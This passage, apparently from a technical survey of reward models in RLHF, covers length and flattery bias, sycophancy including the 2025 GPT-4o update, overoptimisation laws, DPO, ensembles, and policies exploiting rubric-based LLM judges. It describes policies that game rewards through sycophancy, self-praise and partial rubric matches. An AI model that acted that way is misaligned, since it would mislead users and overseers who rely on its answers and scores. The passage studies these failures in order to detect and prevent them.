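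Someone who wants only the first policy can discard the reward, but anyone who downloads a public reward model will train a new policy on it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related problem with chatbots. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on its benchmark trained about equally good chatbots, but performance dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model had learned from different prompts. A developer choosing among decent reward models may therefore gain more from a close match to the policy than from a few extra points on the benchmark.

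### Length as a substitute for quality

A chatbot's reward model takes the whole text as input, including its length, layout and tone, so a developer can't delete the distractors from a list of inputs.

Length was the first of these cues that researchers measured closely. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a reward fitted to human comparisons of long answers to questions. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and the average reward rose by 0.82. When they compared answers of similar length, the reward rose by only 0.02, so 98% of the improvement came from longer answers. Length explained about half of the gain on technical questions labelled by users' votes, and about three quarters on a set of dialogues.

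They also replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores everything except length:

R = 1 − |length/L − 1|

For the long answers, they set L to 156 tokens, so an answer of 156 tokens earns 1 and an answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5. The policy trained on this formula beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, while the one trained on the learned reward beat it in 58%. The language models that judged these comparisons may favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, it was longer than the trained policy's answers but won only 48% of the time.

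This reward model was only 61.5% accurate, and most of what it had learned was to score longer answers higher. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer answers no longer won more often, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, little better than guessing.

Length bias has persisted despite several attempts to remove it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a correlation of 0.37 between length and reward in an 8-billion-parameter model, and an attempted correction raised it to 0.44. Some of the correlation is legitimate, because longer answers often contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which balancing the data by length more than doubled the errors on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. It also argues that blocking one cue pushes the policy towards other cues correlated with it, most likely flattery and a confident tone.

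### Flattery, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested one cue at a time in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest the same. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue. Four reward models fitted to the Skywork comparisons ranked 39.4% of the pairs differently from the majority of these people. For jargon and vagueness, the figure was more than half, which is worse than chance. The models' rankings matched people's most often on lists, which people also like.

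The training data contained weak versions of some of these preferences. People had chosen the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other response had none, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The reward models learned much stronger preferences. Across the rewritten pairs, the cues correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but clearly positively with the reward models' choices (0.36).

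A prompted language model would not have avoided the problem. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. After fine-tuning on extra pairs in which the answer with the cue loses, the reward models disagreed with people less often overall (32.5%, down from 39.4%) but more often on flattery (44.4%, up from 40.6%). Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increase to overcorrection.

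Flattery is part of a wider failure called *sycophancy*, in which a model endorses what the user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes this more common. Their starting point is the policy that earns the most reward after a penalty for KL divergence from the starting policy:

new(y) = start(y) × e^(β r(y)) / Z

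Here y is a response, r is the reward, β sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the starting policy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting policy agrees in 20% of its responses and corrects the user otherwise. If the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction and β is 1, the trained policy agrees with probability 0.2e/(0.2e + 0.8), or 40%. If it scores agreement one point lower, the probability falls to 8%. If the starting policy agreed only 1% of the time, a one-point advantage for agreement would raise that to just under 3%, so training adds little agreement when the starting policy already corrects the user almost every time.

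Whether a reward model favours agreeing with a mistaken user over correcting them can be measured before training. For each of many questions with a mistaken user, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreement received the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. They then sampled responses from another model and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more samples made the chosen response more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and more truthful on the rest. The averages can be a poor guide when optimisation is strong, because a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores may determine the result even if agreement scores lower on average.

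### Changes of wording that should not matter

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some changes are natural, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Others are deliberately confusing, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program.

In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the correct solution always has its answer in a box, and the wrong one always has it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The model had evidently been relying partly on the box, and the original questions could not have revealed this. Of the seven conventional reward models tested, the most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes tested. Generative reward models had similar problems.

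Wu and colleagues reduced this sensitivity by adding a term to the loss:

α × (score of response − score of its paraphrase)²

With α = 10, the average drop in accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points. The drop also shrank on harder chat, safety and reasoning questions, although paraphrasing was the only kind of change used in training. Accuracy on the original pairs was lower, at 90.5% instead of 93.6% for ordinary chat. But when each model selected the best of 64 responses, a language-model judge favoured the more robust model's choices, so a developer who chose between the two by their RewardBench scores would have picked the wrong one.

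### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the effect of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

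OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the users' response. By Sunday 27 April the sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

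The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the fault, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that training had just rewarded. A policy that has learned to earn approval should get good ratings whether or not its advice has improved. Measuring a reward model's accuracy on more data from its training source has the same weakness.

The ratings also came from the people who had written the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this produces more sycophancy than independent labelling, because a user with a mistaken belief tends to approve of answers that share it. Nobody has tested this on the GPT-4o data. OpenAI doesn't quantify how much the ratings contributed and calls its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more generally that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has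 since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems can block a release even when the metrics are good.

### Checks before use

A developer can look for all of these faults before relying on a reward. The easiest way is to test the reward on behaviour that the training data lacks. For the feeding robot, a few dozen pairs comparing a spoon at the mouth with a spoon behind the head would have exposed the problem with the signed distance. For chatbots, developers can use the rewritten answers from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the agreeing and correcting responses from Shapira and colleagues, and the altered pairs from Wu and colleagues.

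Such tests find only the faults that someone thought of, so it is also worth labelling pairs of responses from the policy itself, before and during training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports accuracy on the starting policy's own outputs separately from accuracy on the preference dataset. If new labels are too expensive, comparing scores with those of a second reward model can reveal suspicious cases. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained mainly for harmlessness refused to answer harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while another that was not used in training penalised them. Two models fitted to similar data may share a mistake, so agreement between them is less informative than disagreement.

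A *sensitivity map* shows how much the reward would change if each input changed slightly. In the feeding task, a correct reward would rise as the spoon approaches the mouth and fall once it has passed. Tien and colleagues' map shows that the fitted reward instead rises almost steadily the whole way, even past the mouth. The map can reveal this mistake only if it includes positions beyond the mouth, so the researchers computed it on attempts by the policy trained on that reward.

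Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used saliency maps to guess what a learned reward depended on, then tested the guess with invented inputs. Their agent had to reach a goal square in a small grid, and it hid the goal when it stood on it. The map suggested that the reward depended only on whether a goal was visible. When the researchers deleted the goal from the picture, the reward model returned about 1, as if the agent had arrived. When they added a second goal, it returned about 0 even though the agent had just reached the first.

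But a policy trained on this reward in a world with two goals did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. A map can show that a reward depends on the wrong thing, but not whether this will affect the policy. This mistake would matter in a world where the agent could destroy the goals, because the agent would be rewarded for destroying them.

To find out whether a fault in a learned reward affects the policy, a developer can train a policy on that reward and compare it with behaviour already known to be good, such as a carer's recorded meals. The developer scores both with the reward and asks a person which is better. If the trained policy scores higher but the person prefers the carer, the reward is wrong. This happened with the feeding robot, whose trained policy scored 277 against the carer's 124. If the carer scores higher and the person agrees, the reward may be sound and the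 policy training inadequate. One of Tien and colleagues' HalfCheetah rewards, which had 99.7% accuracy on unseen pairs, produced a policy that ran badly. That policy scored only 190 on the reward, while a good runner scored 816, so it made sense to train the policy further.

Anyone who plans to reuse a reward should also freeze it and train a fresh policy on it, ideally starting from the same kind of model as the intended user will. This requires a full training run, but it is the only one of these checks that would directly have shown that the HalfCheetah rewards of McKinney and colleagues were unfit for training new policies. One run may not be enough, because in their grid world with a single reward network, one new policy could have shown either a clear improvement or a return near zero.

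## How far a learned reward can be optimised

Checks before training will miss some of a reward's faults, so a developer also has to decide how hard to optimise it. Early in policy training, behaviour usually improves as the score rises. Later, the score may keep rising while the behaviour gets worse, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. They have measured where it starts and how much the common remedies delay it.

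### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements in 2022, using the large gold reward model and smaller proxies described earlier. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n responses. They set the starting policy's average gold reward to zero and measured gains in standard deviations of the gold score.

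The gain depended on d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

Best of n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

Each method has its own constants a and b, which also depend on the reward model. The researchers tried several formulas and kept those that fitted best. They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted results up to n = 60,000 well. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails for very small d, where its slope is infinite.

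If a = 1 and b = 0.4 in the reinforcement learning formula, the curve's slope, a − b − b × ln d, reaches zero when ln d = 1.5. The gold reward therefore peaks at d = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, where the gain is 4.48 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.79. The gain falls back to zero at d = 12.2, where ln d = 2.5, and a policy trained beyond that point is worse than the initial policy. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaks after 1,000 steps would lose its entire gain by about step 2,700.

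Larger reward models had a smaller b, while a stayed about the same under reinforcement learning. Small changes in b have a large effect, as the table shows for a = 1.

| b | KL at the peak | Gain at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |
| 0.3 | 106 | 3.09 | 786 |

Gao and colleagues link each constant to a different kind of error. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise with the same spread, picking high scores selects equally for quality and noise, so each extra proxy point brings half a gold point. This noise lowers a, but under these assumptions it can't make the gold reward fall. The fall comes mostly from b, which they attribute to responses unlike those the reward model learned from.

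They also compared two policy sizes. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that a larger policy doesn't need a smaller KL limit, though the researchers warn that their formulas may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward. A limit chosen for one method also doesn't carry over to another, because reinforcement learning reached a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement.

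### How the limit depends on the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, whatever the models' size. Beyond that, more comparisons helped, though the researchers found no simple formula for the effect of data. Quadrupling the number of comparisons substantially improved the gold reward, while training on the same comparisons four times instead of once had no effect on it.

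Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They imagine a large pool of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response has probability p of being a suitable answer to a given prompt. An annotator compares M pairs of responses without knowing which prompt will come up. The policy then sees the labels and the suitable responses, and chooses one. If its KL divergence from a policy that ignores rewards is at most K, its average gain over that policy satisfies

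gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The proof derives two limits, the first from the KL budget K. For any quantity f, the new policy's average of f is at most K plus the logarithm of the starting policy's average of e^f. Let f be t times the amount by which a response's gold reward exceeds the mean. The starting policy does not depend on the rewards, so its average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2), the value for a normal distribution. Dividing by t limits the gain in average gold reward to K/t + tσ²/2. This bound holds for every positive t and is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

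The second limit comes from the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels carry no information about responses that weren't compared, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the policy finds the best suitable response that the annotator saw, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln N) on average. The 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing a response that nobody compared.

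With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, 3,000 comparisons include about 60 responses that suit each prompt, and the labels limit the gain to √(2 × ln 61) = 2.87. With 300,000 comparisons, a hundred times as many, the limit rises by 45% to 4.17. The KL budget worth using rises from 4.1 to 8.7 nats, which corresponds to going from picking the best of about 165 responses to picking the best of about 16,000.

This bound caps the gain from optimisation but doesn't predict that further optimisation will reduce the true reward. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of the bound, using the best possible estimate of each response's reward as the proxy. With that proxy, optimising past the useful budget neither helps nor hurts. With real reward models it does harm, because they make systematic errors on unfamiliar responses. A developer also can't look up p, which stands for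 how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another, so the formula is a better guide to how a budget should grow than to what it should be. The formula also doesn't apply directly to a prompted LLM judge, which has no set of comparisons to count, although policies can overoptimise against it too.

The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt and up to 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, the researchers picked the response with the highest proxy score out of N and recorded the highest average gain in gold reward across many values of N. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak across ten dataset sizes M, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for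 √M and 57.1% for M.

These results are good evidence that returns diminish steeply. For the smallest proxy, they hardly distinguish √(ln M) from ln M, and ln M fitted very slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, √(ln M) fitted significantly better, but by a small margin. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, so part of the benefit may come from variety. They also found the best N by looking at the gold reward, which a developer can't do. They only selected or reweighted existing responses, and nobody has yet tested the law on a policy trained by reinforcement learning or on human labels.

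### Training on comparisons without a reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces the reward of a response y with a quantity computed from the policy itself:

implied reward = c × ln( new(y) / start(y) )

The constant c controls how far the policy moves from its starting point. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

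This doesn't avoid overoptimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of c and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Under all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. In the runs with the loosest limits on KL, the win rate peaked after a quarter of the training data. The smallest models overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, although a quadratic in d did about as well.

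The cause must differ slightly here, because no separate reward model scores the policy's unfamiliar responses. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to the loss, which doesn't determine how much probability the policy gives to responses outside the data. Suppose the starting policy gives responses A and B the same probability, and the dataset contains two labels, one for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives A and B equal probability. It is therefore just as low for a policy that gives each of them 50% as for one that gives each of them 1% and the remaining 98% to a response that nobody judged. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability to responses outside the data.

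A developer can't detect overoptimisation from the training metrics. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implied reward on comparisons had no discernible relationship with the win rate. Correcting for length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### KL penalties and early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that subtracting the usual KL penalty from the reward had the same effect on gold scores as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores than policies trained without it, but their gold scores were no better. The researchers caution that this finding may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

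A KL penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation can also prevent much of the improvement from training. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained policies on single reward models fitted to comparisons, a quarter of which were mislabelled. They needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, which left the final policy significantly worse than it could have been. A KL penalty discourages good and bad changes alike, so this loss of performance is hard to avoid.

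If a penalty works like early stopping, a developer can stop early instead and use less computation. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because the proxy score keeps rising after the true reward has peaked. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward, and bounds how much reward is lost by stopping early. Any such guarantee requires some knowledge of how far the proxy can be from the true reward, because the same proxy scores are compatible with very different true rewards.

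The practical alternative is to save the policy at intervals and have someone compare its responses with the starting policy's. For their baseline at Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, saved the policy every 160 updates and kept the version with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts, as judged by a simulated human rater. With real people, this would take a few thousand judgements, depending on how many versions the developer tests.

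Using a second reward model as the judge is cheaper but can miss the peak, the point after which further optimisation makes the policy worse. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) evaluated policies with both a larger reward model, fitted to the same kind of comparisons as the training rewards, and a prompted language model that had not seen those comparisons. The prompted model detected more overoptimisation. A developer who relies on a judge fitted to the same data will therefore tend to stop too late. Even a developer who stops at the peak needs a better reward to raise it.

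### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Averaging reward models helped new policies in the grid world described earlier, and several teams have tried it with language models. Coste and colleagues fitted five reward models to the same comparisons, each with a different random seed. They combined the scores using a plain average and two pessimistic methods, one that takes the lowest of the five scores and one that subtracts a multiple of their variance from the average.

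Suppose four of the models give a bad response 2 points, and the fifth mistakenly gives it 7. All five give a good response 2.5. The bad response has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Its lowest score is 2, so the worst-case rule picks the good response. The bad response's scores have a variance of 4, so subtracting half the variance from its average leaves 1 point, and this rule also picks the good response.

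The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, most of the reward models had 44 million, and a 7-billion-parameter model served as the gold reward. When the researchers picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimisation, even with a quarter of the labels wrong. The plain average did lead to overoptimisation when labels were wrong. All three methods improved on a single reward model, by about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Under reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation, and they eliminated it once the researchers added a KL penalty of 0.01, without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large.

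Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with comparisons made by people. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models per task. All 25 had nearly the same held-out accuracy, but they scored the responses that optimisation produced differently, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. An ensemble of five reward models from different pretraining runs was therefore more useful than five fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. When Reddit summaries were chosen by best-of-n, those chosen with the first kind of ensemble won 90% of comparisons with the starting policy, compared with 87.3% for the second kind and 85.3% for a single reward model. The method of combining the scores made little difference, and the plain average was usually the best or close to it.

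The ensembles failed when every member made the same mistake. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers had a list format that appeared in only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected training responses. Summaries doubled in length, but a policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less room for error. The researchers suggest that models trained on the same data extrapolate in the same way far from it, so they agree confidently on unfamiliar outputs, where disagreement would be most useful as a warning.

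Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared error costs. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

If each reward model's error has variance σ², averaging five models with independent errors reduces the variance to 0.2σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6σ², and adding more models can't reduce it below 0.5σ². In tests of real reward models, averaging four reduced the variance as much as about 1.5 independent models would. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

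Pessimism can't remove shared error either. If every model overrates a response by one point, the variance of the scores and the gap between the highest and lowest stay the same, and the scores look exactly as they would if the response were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation from the scores alone can distinguish the two cases, so finding such errors requires outside evidence, such as a human label or a program that checks the answer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the resulting policy converges to the best policy for the biased reward.

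Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five models' scores when choosing among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Choosing by the plain average gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although at least one of the 32 was correct for about 37%. None of the more elaborate rules did measurably better. The test had only 120 problems and a weak answering model, so it could have missed a modest benefit like the one Coste and colleagues found. Anyone training five reward models should probably work on making them different from one another before working on the rule for combining them.

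### Fresh labels on the new policy

A developer can have people label responses that are unfamiliar to the reward model and then refit it, instead of guarding against its errors on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gain rises by b × d × ln k. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, four stages would raise the gain at d = 4.48 from 1.79 to 4.28. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. Fresh labels don't help with the random errors that lower a.

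Later experiments found a smaller benefit. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model judging responses in place of people. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, fitted a new reward model and trained a policy on it. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and fell below its starting level. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive at high KL divergence.

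Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but it also gave the reward model four times as much data. Using only the latest round's comparisons still greatly improved on the first round, so the benefit doesn't come from quantity alone. The improvement levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained no matter how the researchers combined the data, the reward models or the policies.

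Starting each round's policy training from the original starting policy also worked best. Policies carried over from the previous round had often already overoptimised, and new labels didn't correct this. Their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. One reason is that long training had made their responses less varied, so reinforcement learning had few distinct responses to compare. A developer who notices overoptimisation should therefore go back to an earlier policy before training on the corrected reward.

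Starting again each round takes a lot of computation. Asghari and colleagues avoid this by updating the reward model and the policy together after every 64 comparisons. Their full method also uses an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. With a 9-billion-parameter policy, fewer than 20,000 comparisons collected this way worked as well as 200,000 comparisons of the starting policy's responses. The saving comes from the choice of pairs as well as the fresh labels. The simulated rater that supplied the labels also judged the result. The researchers extrapolate that the saving would be a thousandfold at a million comparisons.

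Earlier methods with continuous updating improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal, which for each response is the predicted probability that it beats its rival, minus one half. With the constant, a response evenly matched with its rival becomes slightly more likely, rather than keeping the same probability. Adding the constant gave better results than lowering the learning rate or going back to a version from before the collapse.

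In all of these simulations, the gold model that measures success also provides the labels that correct the reward. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out differences between the labels and what people want, such as when labellers choose a response that only appears to do what they asked. If the same people provided new labels, they would repeat that mistake in every round, and a gold reward built from their judgements would keep rising despite these mistakes.

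## How policies exploit rewards supplied by language models

New human labels can repeat the labellers' old mistakes, and a policy can also exploit the mistakes of a prompted language model. A bad response can score well because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric is incomplete. For example, the chest-pain rubric gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance. The judge may wrongly award those points to a response that only mentions that chest pain can be an emergency, an error that a better judge would correct. The judge may also apply every criterion correctly and still give a high score to a response that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, because no criterion covers that. Correcting this second error would require a better rubric.

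### Judges that credit unmet criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two faults separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,519 medical prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. They did the same with 19,806 science prompts. A panel of three stronger models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the responses against the same rubrics, so any gap between the judge's score and the panel's comes from differences in how the two applied the criteria.

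Every 25 training steps, the researchers took 300 test prompts and picked out the criteria that the judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = (weights of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weights of all newly credited criteria)

Suppose the judge newly credits criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel members reject the one with weight 3. The rate is 3/10, or 30%. If even one of them had accepted it, the rate would be zero, so the measure probably understates the judge's errors.

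| Prompts | Judge | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. By the end of the medical run, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit. This was hard to foresee from the error rates before training. Those rates aren't directly comparable with the exploitation rates, because they cover all criteria rather than only new credits, but training also rewards the policy for finding the judge's mistakes.

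The panel can be wrong too, although its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, support the panel's verdict. The HealthBench score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score of the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini in the same way. Each setting had only one training run.

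The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit, then sorted the explanations. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a compound criterion, such as crediting a response that said only "call an ambulance" when the criterion was "call an ambulance and do not drive". In 35%, it treated something implied or missing as if the response had stated it. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or the general topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were almost the same. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements should therefore help with either judge, though each response would then need more verdicts.

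Three frontier models are an expensive way to find out when to stop training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that uses only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten responses, and compare how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the rubric:

gap = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average with the rubric)

If the averages are −1.5 and −1.2, the gap is −0.3. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write responses that meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so with GPT-4o-mini it never showed that the policy had stopped improving. But the gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric leaves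 out.

Policies begin exploiting some of a judge's biases much sooner than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature. On instruction-following prompts, a 4-billion-parameter policy began exploiting a bonus for certain words at about step 116, a bonus for a particular format at step 301 and a bonus for praising itself at step 478.

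The order matched how often each feature accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps. The odds of finding the feature in a successful response, divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, were 1.09 for the words, 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise. Training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it appears in, so the policy soon has plenty of chances to collect the bonus. The same relation held on medical prompts, but only six runs showed exploitation. In two others the policy never found the bonus.

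The policy that learned to praise itself scored 23.7% on a strict instruction-following test, down from 31.7% before training, while a policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3%. But the self-praising policy scored higher on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares responses, by 10.5 to 8.5, so a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have chosen the policy that was worse at following instructions.

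### Criteria that leave out what matters

In the medical run with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three models to compare the trained policy's responses with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

On a seven-point scale, the judges without rubrics rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The composition of the rubrics probably explains much of this. Criteria that rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, made up about 90% of the rubrics' weight. Criteria that depended on whether claims were true or on avoiding something undesirable made up only 8.6%. During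 training, the share of the first kind of criteria that responses satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Weighted by each kind's share of the rubric, the rise adds roughly 13 points to the reward and the fall subtracts about 0.2. The policy therefore lost little reward when its responses became longer and made more false claims.

This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble. HealthBench's rubrics are less imbalanced, but still put 76% of their weight on things to include. This may be why the policy's score on that benchmark kept improving while judges without rubrics rated its answers as getting worse.

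The evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not test whether rubrics with more negative criteria would have prevented the decline. Judges without rubrics may also be biased against long answers, though that wouldn't explain the lower marks for factual correctness unless the bias affected those ratings too. A stronger judge limited the decline. In medicine, overall quality fell by about one point with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini.

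A rubric can also require a false claim, like the one that rewarded an unsupported inference about preventing an infection. *ImpossibleRubrics* measured how often this happens when the evidence can't support the requested conclusion. A language model read each generated rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well under it. The rubric failed if this answer made unsupported claims and still scored at least as high as an honest one. Eleven language models generated rubrics for 150 questions, and their failure rates ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini.

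These rates depend heavily on how the checker decides that an answer is dishonest. For one set of 45 rubrics and answers, changing only the checker raised the failure rate from 33% to 76%. The ranking of the generators is therefore more informative than the absolute rates, though it too holds only for this checker and these questions. Reference rubrics that followed the evidence closely never failed on the 45 hardest questions, so the generated rubrics caused the failures rather than the questions.

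### Judges that reason before scoring

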